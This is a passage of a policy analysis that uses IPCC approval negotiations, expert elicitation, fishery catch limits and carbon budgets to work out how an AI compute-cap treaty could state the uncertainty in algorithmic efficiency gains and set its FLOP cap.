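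IPCC authors use calibrated terms for key findings in general, including those that almost everyone accepts. Bommasani admires how these authors reach agreement through discussion instead of voting, but wrongly describes the terms as what they use when consensus fails. If authors saved the terms for disputes, readers would learn to treat any rating as a sign of disagreement.

The conference's ties to industry are a more serious problem for a compute cap. AI companies help fund NeurIPS, and their staff attend in large numbers and hold some of its leadership positions. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. Those rules may work for many topics, but a finding about g would directly affect how much compute the companies could legally use.

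Bommasani, writing before the UN panel existed, warns that parallel efforts to form a consensus could fragment it. If the panel starts to grade findings, NeurIPS might be more useful as a place to criticise the panel's drafts than as a rival to it.

### Asking experts in a structured way

Expert elicitation is a structured method for collecting people's judgements as probabilities. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend it where appropriate, and under criterion F a formal survey of experts can support a full probability distribution. It is attractive for g because there are few independent studies and the most cited intervals are already personal judgements, though each comes from one person.

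An elicitation for g might begin with a precise question, such as how much training compute a developer will need in 2028 to match a named 2026 model on a named test. Each expert would privately write down a median, a low value and a high value, with reasons. The group would then debate the answers, and members could revise their own. Organisers would publish the individual distributions as well as the combined one, because an average could hide a split like the one between Scher and Tadepalli.

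The organisers could get numbers for the conditional problem most directly by asking every question twice, once for a world without a treaty and once for a world with a cap. A pilot study cited by Bengio and colleagues shows that such conditions matter. Skilled generalist forecasters gave an 8% probability that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, but forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

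In the same study, experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% to the original question, more than twice the generalists' figure, so the result depends heavily on who answers. Some of the people best informed about g work at AI companies and know the true compute figures, but their employers have a stake in the answer, and outsiders could not check what they say.

Experts can also err in the same direction. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, also cited by Bengio and colleagues, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports a top score of 88% in 2026, on a set that includes harder problems. One early result does not refute a 50% forecast, but this one came several years early, which is a large miss. If experts also underestimate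 g, even a well-run elicitation would produce a distribution centred too low.

The main weakness of a survey is that it adds no new data. Thirty experts who have read the same few studies don't provide independent lines of evidence, so their agreement could raise confidence more than it should. Ho would like to see the retraining experiments repeated with more compute, and tests of how much progress researchers make when compute is scarce. Those tests would provide direct evidence about the rate of progress under a compute cap, where the evidence is weakest.

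## How governments negotiate the terms

Governments must approve a graded finding before it appears in the Summary for Policymakers. Delegates can question any likelihood term or confidence level in the draft, and they often do. A finding about g would go through the same review if an AI panel copied the IPCC's procedure.

### From the draft to the approved text

Outside experts review the first draft of the report, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone review the third. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service whose writers attend the sessions, outlines these stages in *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025). Delegates may receive the final version of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the approval session opens.

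At the session, a co-chair of the working group shows the text on a screen, one sentence at a time. Delegates propose changes, and authors explain the science or offer new wording. If the disagreement continues, the co-chair sends the sentence to a contact group, which is a smaller meeting with its own chairs, or to a "huddle", a short informal talk among the delegates who disagree. Either group then brings back a new version. Once nobody objects, the co-chair declares the sentence approved and moves to the next.

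Governments negotiate the text without voting, and under the IPCC's principles they should make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a country can have its differing view recorded, and a scientific disagreement can go into the report itself, for instance in a footnote. The IPCC also requires authors to record scientifically valid views that differ from the consensus.

Governments also accept the chapters behind the summary as a whole. Under the IPCC's procedures, acceptance means that they consider the text comprehensive, objective and balanced. According to *IPCC Process*, an archived guide, governments can no longer change the chapters, though they can note substantial disagreements. Authors may still make changes needed to keep a chapter consistent with the approved summary.

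Authors' main power in the negotiation is that they can refuse wording the chapters do not support, because every sentence in the summary has to agree with the chapters. Governments can change the wording and emphasis or leave out a finding. In 2014, for example, they removed charts of emissions by countries' income level from the summary on limiting climate change, while the longer report kept them.

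A delegation's influence also depends on whether it can stay to the end. A 2025 session in Hangzhou ended more than 30 hours late, and many of the smallest delegations, mostly from small islands and the least developed countries, had left before the final decisions.

### Human influence on the climate, 1995 to 2021

The IPCC's best-known finding has gone through approval five times.

| Year | Approved term | Claim it covered |
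|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests" | There is a discernible human influence on the climate |
| 2001 | Likely | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
| 2007 | Very likely | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century |
| 2013 | Extremely likely | Human influence was the dominant cause of that warming |
| 2021 | Unequivocal (a statement of fact) | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

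The draft that delegates discussed in Madrid in 1995 described the human influence on climate as "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after a long debate governments settled on "discernible". Ben Santer, lead author on the underlying chapter, revised it after the session, and critics accused him of deleting doubts for political reasons. Santer and the IPCC answered that the revisions responded to review comments. Some popular accounts therefore say that oil exporters weakened the science, while others say that politics strengthened it. The published chapter also uses the word "discernible".

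In 2007 governments approved the term "very likely" with a footnote explaining that the remaining uncertainty was "based on current methodologies". The footnote did not change the term, but it gave doubters a reservation to cite.

The terms became stronger with every report, even though some governments wanted weaker ones, but the claims also changed. In 2013 the claim was that humans had caused more than half of the warming. In 2021 the headline claim was only that humans had caused some of it, which takes less evidence, so authors could state it as fact. They gave the amount in a separate sentence with a "likely" range. An AI panel could do the same with g, stating as fact that it is above 1 and rating its size separately.

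### A missing confidence level in 2007

In April 2007 the working group on impacts met in Brussels to approve its part of the Fourth Assessment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007) lists 366 participants. The volume's first chapter states with "very high confidence" that climate change is already affecting natural systems on all continents and in most oceans. The matching sentence in the approved summary makes almost the same claim without a confidence level.

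Press reports from Brussels said the summary omitted the confidence level as a compromise, after China and Saudi Arabia pushed for a lower one. Confidence levels still represented probabilities at the time, so the dispute was over a number as well as a word. The chapter kept its rating, but ministers who read only the summary would not have seen it.

A *Washington Post* story excerpted in Resilience's *Climate* (2007) gives a different term, describing a near-final draft with "high confidence" that greenhouse gases from human activity were already changing ecosystems. That claim is about the cause of the changes, whereas the sentence without a confidence level is about whether they are happening. The approved summary rates a claim much like the *Post*'s as "likely", so both accounts of the draft may be right about different sentences.

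### Three objections in 2021

Governments approved the physical science summary of the Sixth Assessment online between 26 July and 6 August 2021. *Uncertainty*, a chapter in a book edited by De Pryck and Hulme (2022), uses the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record to follow disputes over the terms. Saudi Arabia raised such disputes most persistently. In its opening statement, it criticised wording outside the IPCC's scales and asked for more clarity about the uncertainties in models.

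The first dispute was over the headline statement on human influence, which contained the word "unequivocally". Saudi Arabia objected. India argued that confidence and likelihood differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair of the working group, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Delegates compromised by naming the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" rather than the "climate system", which Saudi Arabia accepted after a small edit. The chapter on human influence also states this finding as a fact.

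Delegates also discussed whether greenhouse gases were the "main" or the "dominant" driver of a change. Saudi Arabia preferred "main", arguing that "dominant" was not a calibrated term and that "more than 50%" meant "likely" rather than "very likely". If the record is accurate, this argument confuses the share of a change that a driver causes with the probability that it causes that share. In the approved summary, "very likely" is the probability that greenhouse gases were the main driver of warming in the lower atmosphere since 1979, and a footnote defines a main driver as one responsible for more than 50% of the change. Even read as a probability, "more than 50%" would match "more likely than not", which is weaker than "likely".

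Germany, by contrast, asked why the authors called it "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors answered that natural variability could temporarily mask the difference in the near term or at low levels of warming. The approved sentence kept "virtually certain".

The authors' term survived in all three cases. The first compromise arguably made the sentence sharper, because "atmosphere, ocean, and land" is more specific than "climate system". The chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's book argues that Saudi Arabia used demands for precision to slow the meeting and raise doubts. Objections can delay a text even when they fail to change it, but we cannot prove delegates' motives from a record of what they said, and someone sincerely worried about consistency might make many of the same objections.

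### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

The Seventh Assessment has not yet reached its first approval session, but governments have already bargained over scientific wording. In Hangzhou they negotiated the outlines of the three main volumes. One chapter in the physical science outline was titled "Abrupt changes, tipping points and high impact events in the Earth system". A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly.

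India and Saudi Arabia wanted to remove "tipping points" from the title. Russia suggested "system-specific critical thresholds", and India later proposed "low probability, high impact events". Switzerland, Senegal, France and others defended the original focus. The co-chairs also wanted to keep the term, since many experts had stressed its importance and the literature on it had grown. After several days and a huddle, governments agreed on "Abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and critical thresholds, including tipping points". They added a footnote defining the term and deleted an item on case studies and storylines.

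The new title keeps the term but places it after two others. It also describes events as "low-likelihood" before any author has assessed how likely they are. No chapters have been written at the outline stage, so authors cannot cite their own findings to reject a phrase.

Smaller edits had mixed results. Saudi Arabia failed to get "limitations and uncertainties" into an item on the causes of large-scale changes. It did get "projected" added to a title about future temperatures, although a co-chair explained that "future" already implied it. Saudi Arabia also wanted to replace the "limits" of carbon sinks, such as forests and oceans, with their "resilience", but governments settled on a phrase with neither word.

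Governments also argued about confidence. Saudi Arabia opposed an expert meeting on tipping points because it might overstate confidence in them. Panama and Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, answered that experts should meet because there was no consensus. Governments postponed the decision.

Governments have even argued over the words used to describe how many of them agree. The minutes of a 2024 session described "general support" for working more closely with the UN's biodiversity panel. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025), Saudi Arabia refused to approve minutes with such "quantifiers". Germany, France and Chile wanted the minutes to name the countries behind each view, which Saudi Arabia also opposed.

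The argument continued in Bangkok in March 2026. Panama asked for the names and numbers of speakers. India replied that numbers did not matter in a body that works by consensus. Governments again put off approving the minutes of three sessions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Saudi Arabia and India wanted every decision, including procedural ones, to require consensus. The Netherlands warned that this would hamper decision-making. Governments left the review of the rules open.

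In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time in a row to reach consensus on when to publish the three main volumes. They disagreed mainly over whether all three should appear before a UN review of climate action in 2028. The chair suspended the session, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports. In December governments agreed on a budget for 2027, which avoided an immediate halt, but deferred the timetable to a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

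### The moves and how they ended

These episodes contain most of the ways in which a government can try to change an uncertain finding.

| Move | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a level | "Very high confidence" in the 2007 impacts summary | Approved sentence has no level |
| Ask for a level where authors gave none | India on "unequivocally", 2021 | Authors refused |
| Ask to remove a level and state a fact | Germany on "virtually certain", 2021 | Authors refused |
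| Delete numbers | Charts of emissions by income level, 2014 | Summary lost them, longer report kept them |
| Add a qualifier | "Limitations and uncertainties", 2025 | Governments refused |
| Add a footnote | "Current methodologies", 2007; definition of tipping points, 2025 | Approved |
| Drop an item | Case studies and storylines, 2025 | Deleted |

The authors resisted changes most successfully where they had a clear assessment to defend, as with "virtually certain". Governments could remove material more easily, because a shorter summary can still agree with the chapters. These disputes are not a random sample, since they are the ones that became well known or were well recorded.

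Footnotes can make a text clearer or more doubtful. The 2021 definition of "main driver" specified what share of the warming the term referred to. The 2007 footnote on methodologies added almost no information, because every estimate depends on current methods.

### Whether approval weakens findings

Comparing drafts with approved summaries is the most direct test. Mach and colleagues did this for the Fifth Assessment and found that the summaries mostly grew longer during approval. John Houghton, a former co-chair of the physical science group, wrote in 2007 that no changes had ever been made for political or ideological reasons. Social scientists have since challenged his claim, which is hard to reconcile with the missing confidence level from Brussels.

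Such comparisons miss what authors leave out beforehand. Janzwood's interviews, cited in the chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's book, suggest that authors anticipate objections and choose which statements to defend in the summary and which to keep in the chapters or the Technical Summary, a longer digest that governments scrutinise less. A draft might then pass almost unchanged because its authors had already removed whatever would have drawn objections.

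Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 uncertainty terms in the 2013 physical science volume, of which 1,979 were confidence levels and 1,212 were likelihood terms. They ranked confidence from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). For likelihood, they used six ranks and put opposites in the same rank, since "very unlikely" expresses as much certainty as "very likely".

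In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence levels were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The average confidence was 3.3, slightly above medium, and the average likelihood rank was 3.5, halfway between "likely" and "very likely". The strongest categories, such as "virtually certain", made up at most 8% of the terms in any part of the volume. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone remarkably conservative, given how firmly scientists agree that humans are warming the climate.

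One proposed explanation is the IPCC's guidance, which encourages authors to report improbable extremes and to leave well-established facts without a rating. Another is the complexity of the subject, because an effect can be certain even when many of its causes are not. For example, the 2013 summary states as fact that the climate system has gained energy since the Industrial Revolution. Of the ten contributing factors listed, four have high or very high confidence and six have medium or low confidence.

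The third explanation is "seepage", in which scientists become more cautious because hostile critics are waiting for a mistake. In 2007 the IPCC wrongly called it "very likely" that Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035, and critics used the error to attack the whole report. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues think seepage may be the main motive. They cite a study in which the IPCC's language was more cautious than that of a group of climate sceptics. But that comparison cannot show how the IPCC would write without such critics, and the count cannot separate the three explanations.

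The count also makes the volume look less certain than it is. It leaves out plain facts, which are the firmest findings. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues want the IPCC to give these facts their own top category. Many of the "likely" terms describe ranges, and authors choose how wide a range to report. In 2021, for example, the IPCC gave both a "likely" and a "very likely" range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and the second had a stronger term only because it was wider.

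The figures allow a rough check on governments' influence. If delegates systematically lowered the terms, the summary should express less certainty than the chapters, which delegates do not edit. But its averages are close to those of the chapters and the Technical Summary, which are between 3.1 and 3.5 on both scales. The check is weak because authors tend to pick firmer findings for the summary, and some softening by delegates could have brought its average back down to the chapters' level.

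On the evidence so far, government approval sometimes weakens a prominent sentence and sometimes makes one more precise, but it does not consistently lower the IPCC's terms. Omissions before or during the session probably have a larger effect, but they are much harder to measure.

### The same moves on a sentence about g

Deleting a confidence level from a climate summary makes it less informative but doesn't change any country's emissions limit. Under a compute treaty, the same edit could change the law. Suppose the treaty lowered the cap each year by the largest factor that the panel's approved summary rated at least "likely". Suppose also that the draft summary contained two findings, that g was likely above 2 and that it was likely above 1.5. The rule and the summary are invented, but the thresholds come from the grading above.

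The next table shows what a cap of 10^24 FLOP would become after two years if governments changed the draft and the treaty then applied the same factor in both years.

| Change during approval | Yearly factor | Revised cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| "Likely" becomes "more likely than not" for g above 2 | 1.5 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| "Fell substantially" replaces both numbers | None | 10^24 |
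| Governments drop both findings | None | 10^24 |
| Governments add a finding that g was likely above 3 | 3 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

Under the draft, a developer could not lawfully train a model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. After one change of term, it could.

If the treaty counted only findings with high confidence, a delegate could also ask the authors to add a confidence level to the finding that g was above 2. They would probably choose "medium", and the finding would no longer count. A qualifier such as "for models trained on public data" might be accurate, but a company with private data could argue that the finding did not apply to its models.

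The authors' power to refuse unsupported wording would work better against some of these moves than others. They could reject "likely above 3" because the published estimates disagree about it. "More likely than not above 2" would be harder to reject because the likelihood ranges overlap, so a finding with a probability of 76% or 90% is also more likely than not. The authors could object that the weaker term hides what they know, but they could not call it false. They would have a stronger case against a change in confidence level, because those levels do not overlap.

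IPCC authors face the same imbalance, but the stakes would be higher in a compute treaty. Countries with large AI companies would often gain from a lower g, because it would leave the cap higher. Countries without such companies might push for a higher g. Some governments could want both a lower and a higher g, if they hoped to restrain a rival more than their own developers. Before speaking, delegates would know exactly how many FLOP each term was worth.

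A government could also block any agreement. The IPCC's deadlock over its timetable began in January 2024 and was still unresolved in December 2026, but it did not change anyone's emissions target. If a compute treaty kept its old cap whenever governments failed to approve a new finding, a similar 35-month deadlock would leave the cap about 25 times too loose at g = 3.

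## Should the cap itself carry a confidence level or a range

IPCC terms grade claims, which can be true or false. A cap is a decision, so if a drafter copied the IPCC closely and set the 2028 cap at "10^23 FLOP (medium confidence)", it would be hard to say what "medium confidence" meant. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP could also point out that the people who set the limit were only moderately sure of it.

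### A finding, a tolerance and an operative number

A revised cap involves three things. The finding is what scientists conclude about g, such as "g was likely above 2 (medium confidence)". The tolerance is the largest probability the parties will accept of lowering the cap too little, which would let developers lawfully train more capable models than before. The operative number is the limit in FLOP that developers must follow.

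A tolerance depends on how much the parties fear a dangerous model and how much they would miss the useful ones, so evidence that can change a finding cannot settle the tolerance.

Two governments could accept the invented panel's estimate that g is 3, with a 90% interval of 2 to 5, and still ask for different caps. One accepts even odds that the cap is too high, so it divides 10^24 by 3 and asks for 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after a year. The other accepts only a 5% chance, so it divides by 5 and asks for 2 × 10^23. They agree on the science and differ only in how much risk they accept. But if they mention only the caps, they will appear to disagree about algorithms, and each will look for an estimate of g that supports its own cap.

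There are practical reasons to assign a confidence level to the finding behind the cap but state the cap itself as a single number. A training run either complies or it doesn't, inspectors need one figure to check against, and a range would encourage every developer to go up to its top. There is also a case for publishing the uncertainty beside the number, so that readers can see which part of the cap is policy and the next reviewers know what to check. US fisheries and the IPCC's carbon budgets both provide some evidence on these points.

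### Catch limits in US fisheries

Since 2006, US law has required annual catch limits for managed fish stocks, and eight regional councils set them. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Fact Sheet* explains the steps. A scientific committee estimates the overfishing limit (OFL), the largest annual catch that would not amount to overfishing. The committee then recommends a lower figure, the acceptable biological catch (ABC), and the council sets the catch limit at or below it.

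The gap between OFL and ABC depends on two numbers. Sigma (σ) measures the scientific uncertainty in the OFL, and the scientists choose it. P* is the accepted probability of overfishing. The council chooses that as a matter of policy, up to a maximum of 0.45 for groundfish such as rockfish. If errors in the OFL are log-normal, the buffer follows from this formula, which reproduces the published values:

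ABC = OFL × exp(z × σ)

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share P* of the probability below it. It is zero when P* is 0.5 and negative when P* is smaller.

| σ | P* | z | ABC as a share of OFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.45 | −0.126 | 95.6% |
| 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.253 | 91.3% |
| 1.44 | 0.45 | −0.126 | 83.4% |

The top row matches the old default for well-studied stocks, which *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (2019) gives as a factor of 0.956. The bottom row uses the σ implied by cuts of about 17% in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's (2016) table of limits.

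The 0.36 came from *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011), which compared repeated assessments of 17 species. A typical assessment reported an error of 18%, but the spread between assessments of the same stock was 37%. Pacific whiting is among the best-studied fish on that coast, yet 15 assessments put its 1985 spawning stock anywhere from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. Ralston and colleagues call their method somewhat ad hoc and treat the result as a lower bound, since it leaves out errors in forecasting and in the target fishing rate.

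Estimates of g have the same problem. In their 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues got a central value of 6 from their main statistical model. They also looked directly at AI models that matched earlier ones with less compute, a method they consider quite unreliable, and found reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. A third approach, listed in the Epoch AI review, gave 20. Estimates from one team and one set of benchmarks therefore give a cap after one year of 1.7 × 10^23, 1.0 × 10^23 or 5 × 10^22 FLOP, depending on the method.

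The fishery scientists later raised σ. The federal fisheries agency (NMFS 2019) reported that the new values would lower some catch limits for 2021 and 2022, partly because they reduce limits more for stocks that scientists assess infrequently. A treaty panel could likewise widen its distribution for g if g had not been measured recently.

The law also bars a council from setting its catch limit above the level its scientists recommend, according to NMFS. National guidelines require the buffer to achieve a "specific, acceptable risk of overfishing" (Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council, 2015), so the accepted risk has to be explicit. The limit on the fishing fleet is still one number per stock or group of stocks.

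### A carbon budget for each probability

A remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below a given level. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* gives several budgets for each level, one for each probability of staying below it. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) updates them using the IPCC's method. All figures are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

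| Temperature limit and start date | 17% chance | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, from 2020 (IPCC) | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.5°C, from 2026 (Forster) | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 2°C, from 2020 (IPCC) | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |
| 2°C, from 2026 (Forster) | 1,800 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

The table separates the scientific finding from the tolerance for risk. Scientists supply the whole row, and a government that wants to use it has to pick a column. At 2025 emissions of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the 1.5°C budget lasts eight years in the 17% column and less than nine months in the 83% column. But none of these numbers is binding, because no treaty divides a carbon budget among countries or punishes anyone for exceeding it.

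The percentages also account only for uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide and, in the IPCC version, some additional feedbacks. An "83% chance" therefore assumes that the rest of the calculation is right. The notes to the 2021 table list other uncertainties separately. The uncertainty about how temperatures change after emissions reach net zero is 420 billion tonnes either way, almost as large as the central 1.5°C budget. Forster adds that with a fuller set of uncertainties, the budget for a high chance of staying below a low temperature limit becomes negative.

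### Testing the case for a single figure

Inspectors can't always tell whether a run complies with the cap, because there is no agreed way to count FLOP. If two accepted counting methods differ by 20%, a run could be legal under one and illegal under the other. Fishery councils can allow for imperfect control of the catch by setting a target below the legal limit, separately from the buffer for scientific uncertainty. A developer under a cap of 10^23 FLOP could similarly plan for 8 × 10^22. Writing the cap as a range would not help, because readers could not tell how much of its width came from counting and how much from g.

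If the law sets the cap between 2 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the lower end forbids nothing. There is little evidence of how parties behave when given a range, and the closest comes from fisheries. The Pacific council may choose any P* up to 0.45, and its 2016 table lists 0.45 for all ten rockfish species listed alphabetically from rosethorn to vermilion. Ten species are a small sample, and the council may have thought 0.45 cautious enough. Still, parties that can choose their own tolerance within a range will probably end up at its looser end.

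Inspectors need exact figures to measure against, which a confidence level doesn't provide, but they can work with more than one figure. MIRI's draft treaty already sets two thresholds, requiring approval between them and banning anything above the higher one. This range is useful because each end has its own rule. If g were very uncertain, the parties could set the ban at a high estimate of the right cap and require approval from a low estimate upwards.

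### Testing the case for publishing the uncertainty

Publishing the uncertainty exposes the policy choice only if people see it. IGCC's key findings, a short summary of the climate update, headline a remaining budget of 130 billion tonnes. The next line describes this as a central estimate but gives no probability. That budget gives even odds of staying below 1.5°C, which is a riskier choice than the Pacific council is allowed to make about rockfish. A treaty could make its choice visible by putting the tolerance in the same sentence as the cap, for example "5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, chosen to give a 67% chance that permitted capability has not risen".

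The claim about the next review holds up better. The central 1.5°C budget fell by about 370 billion tonnes between the two tables, and Forster gives a breakdown of the causes. Emissions over that period used up about 250 billion tonnes. Better modelling of gases and particles other than carbon dioxide removed about 100 billion, and newer scenarios and a higher estimate of current warming account for the rest. The modelling change alone was twice the present gap between the 50% and 67% columns. If a compute cap fell fivefold at one review, developers would want a similar breakdown, because without one they would suspect that the panel had changed its benchmarks.

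A published distribution also makes rival estimates testable. Suppose a review found that g had been 15 in the previous year. A value of 15 or more has a 37% chance under the log-normal curve fitted to Ho's interval but less than a 1% chance under Tadepalli's distribution, so the panel would have good reason to trust Tadepalli's estimate less. A measured g of 3 would be far less informative, because it would be unsurprising under both. The measurement would also have errors, so one review would rarely be enough to decide between the estimates.

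A full distribution also lets others work out which unknown contributes most to the uncertainty. Tadepalli did this for the question of whether AI could keep accelerating its own development. In that analysis, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. A treaty panel could run the same analysis on its cap before deciding what to measure next.

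### Four ways to write the cap

The examples below use Ho's estimate of g for a cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and is one year old.

| Design | What the treaty would state | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number | 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP | Everyone knows what is legal | Hides both the estimate and the tolerance |
| Number with a published distribution | 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, with the distribution, its grade and the 67% tolerance alongside | Clear and open to checking | Parties may still pick a number that does not match the distribution |
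| Range | 2 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Shows the uncertainty | Works as a cap of 5 × 10^23 |
| Percentile | Whatever number gives a 67% chance under the agreed distribution | Moves with the science without a new negotiation over the number | Needs one agreed distribution |

Readers can interpret a cap very differently if it is stated without a confidence level. A cap of 10^23 FLOP after one year is low enough if g was at most 10. The chance of that is 35% according to Scher, 50% according to Ho and 99% according to Tadepalli. One government could sign thinking the cap was risky while another thought it was extremely cautious, and the text would not show that they disagreed.

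A published distribution solves that problem but may create a legal one, because a developer accused of exceeding the cap could cite the uncertainty in the annex as a defence. The treaty would need a clause making the number binding whatever the annex contains.

The percentile design has precedents, including two for marine mammals that Ralston and colleagues mention. The International Whaling Commission's procedure sets catch limits close to the 40th percentile of a calculated distribution, and a US method triggers action at a level that depends on the 20th percentile of the latest abundance estimate. The Gulf Council's *ABC Control Rule* (2011) defines the acceptable catch for its best-assessed fish as the "yield at P*".

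In the Gulf, however, a table sets P* according to how much scientists know about the stock, so a scientist who rates the evidence as weaker also changes the accepted risk. The Pacific council's division of labour is easier to follow and would suit a treaty better.

Even a cap defined as a percentile has to be converted to a specific number before it can bind anyone, because a developer should not have to run a statistical model to find out whether a training run is legal. The percentile and published-distribution designs therefore look the same to developers. They differ in how much freedom governments keep once the scientists have finished their work.

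### Working out a percentile cap

Suppose that ln g follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. For a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP, the percentile cap after one year is:

cap = 10^24 × exp(−(m + z × s))

This is the fishery formula with a different sign convention. Here z is the standard normal value with the desired chance of success below it, which is 0 for 50%, 0.44 for 67% and 1.28 for 90%. Success means the cap fell at least as fast as algorithms improved. For Ho, m is ln 10 = 2.30 and s is 1.26, so the 67% cap is 10^24 × exp(−(2.30 + 0.44 × 1.26)), or about 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

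Tadepalli's distribution needs a slightly different version, because there it is the logarithm of ln g that follows a bell curve:

cap = 10^24 × exp(−0.92 × exp(0.40 × z))

The table gives the results in FLOP. The mixture gives Ho and Tadepalli equal weight, as a panel might if it could not choose between them.

| Source for g | 50% | 67% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 4.0 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
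| Equal mixture | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| Ho | 1.0 × 10^23 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^22 |
| Scher | 5.0 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 5.0 × 10^21 |

The choice of source usually matters more than the choice of percentile. Going from 50% to 67% lowers Ho's cap by a factor of 1.7 and Tadepalli's by 1.2, whereas the gap between the two sources is fourfold at 50% and nearly sixfold at 67%. A large change in percentile can matter more if the distribution is wide. For example, moving from 50% to 90% lowers Ho's cap fivefold, which exceeds the gap between the sources at 50%. Even so, Tadepalli's 90% cap is twice as high as Ho's 50% cap, so a party that demands 90% confidence could end up with a looser cap than one that accepts 50%.

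This is why a likelihood without a confidence level can mislead. Each of the two 67% caps is "likely" to be low enough according to its own source. A reader who sees only that word cannot know that another respectable estimate would have put the cap six times higher or lower. Adding a confidence level would at least warn them. Tadepalli similarly warns that the share of simulated cases with a given outcome is not the probability of that outcome, because the data are too noisy to support one.

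Mixing the sources turns their disagreement into a wider distribution. The mixture's cap falls eightfold between 50% and 90%, more than either source's cap does alone. The wider distribution represents the uncertainty better, for the same reason the fishery scientists used the spread between assessments. It also makes the choice of tolerance matter more, and parties that wanted a different cap would probably argue about the weights given to each source.

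The IPCC asks for high confidence before giving a full distribution, and the evidence on g does not yet support that. A strict percentile design would therefore make the law depend on a distribution that IPCC authors would decline to provide. Fishery managers avoided this problem by setting σ by convention, with larger values for stocks they know less about. Governments could do the same for g, but they should then call the result an agreed margin, not a 67% probability. For a first treaty, a fixed number published alongside the competing distributions and the chosen tolerance looks like the better design.

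The fishery tolerances would be a poor guide for setting the cap. With Ho's distribution, a P* of 0.45 lowers the central cap by only 15%, to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A fishery council that allows too much fishing in one year can usually cut the catch in the next, but if a treaty body allowed a dangerous model to be trained, lowering the cap afterwards would not remove it.

### Adding the margin only once

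After the first year, the cap also depends on whether g changes from year to year. Under Ho's distribution, the 90% cap after two years is 4 × 10^20 FLOP if g is unknown but constant. If each year's rate is an independent draw, a high year can offset a low one, and the 90% cap is about 1 × 10^21 FLOP. An agreed distribution would have to specify which assumption applies.

Parties could also add the safety margin twice by accident. Suppose they adopt Ho's 90% cap of 2 × 10^22 after one year, and a review then finds that g was 10. That year no longer needs a margin, because its g is now known. For the next cap, they should divide the original cap of 10^24 by the measured 10 and then by 50 for the year ahead, which gives 2 × 10^21. If they instead divide last year's cap by 50, they get 4 × 10^20, five times stricter than they intended. Fishery scientists avoid this by calculating each new limit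 from a current estimate of the stock rather than from the previous limit.

### When nobody knows where danger begins

These percentages all concern whether the permitted capability has risen since the treaty began. They don't show that the starting cap was safe, since nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would take. Scaling laws aren't enough to determine that number, as MIRI explains, because they predict a model's error on text, and someone would still have to connect that error to real-world abilities. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

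MIRI's cap starts so low because its drafters are unsure where the truly unacceptable level lies. They expect it to be above today's best models, but they don't know how far above, and they worry that current systems may be close to some dangerous abilities. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right decision is to brake hard.

They acknowledge that this is a gamble. They are betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement. Nobody would monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP, so they are also betting that illegal research won't make that amount sufficient. Between the two thresholds, inspectors would probably allow only algorithms from a list of those that existed before the agreement. If that worked, g would hardly matter in that range.

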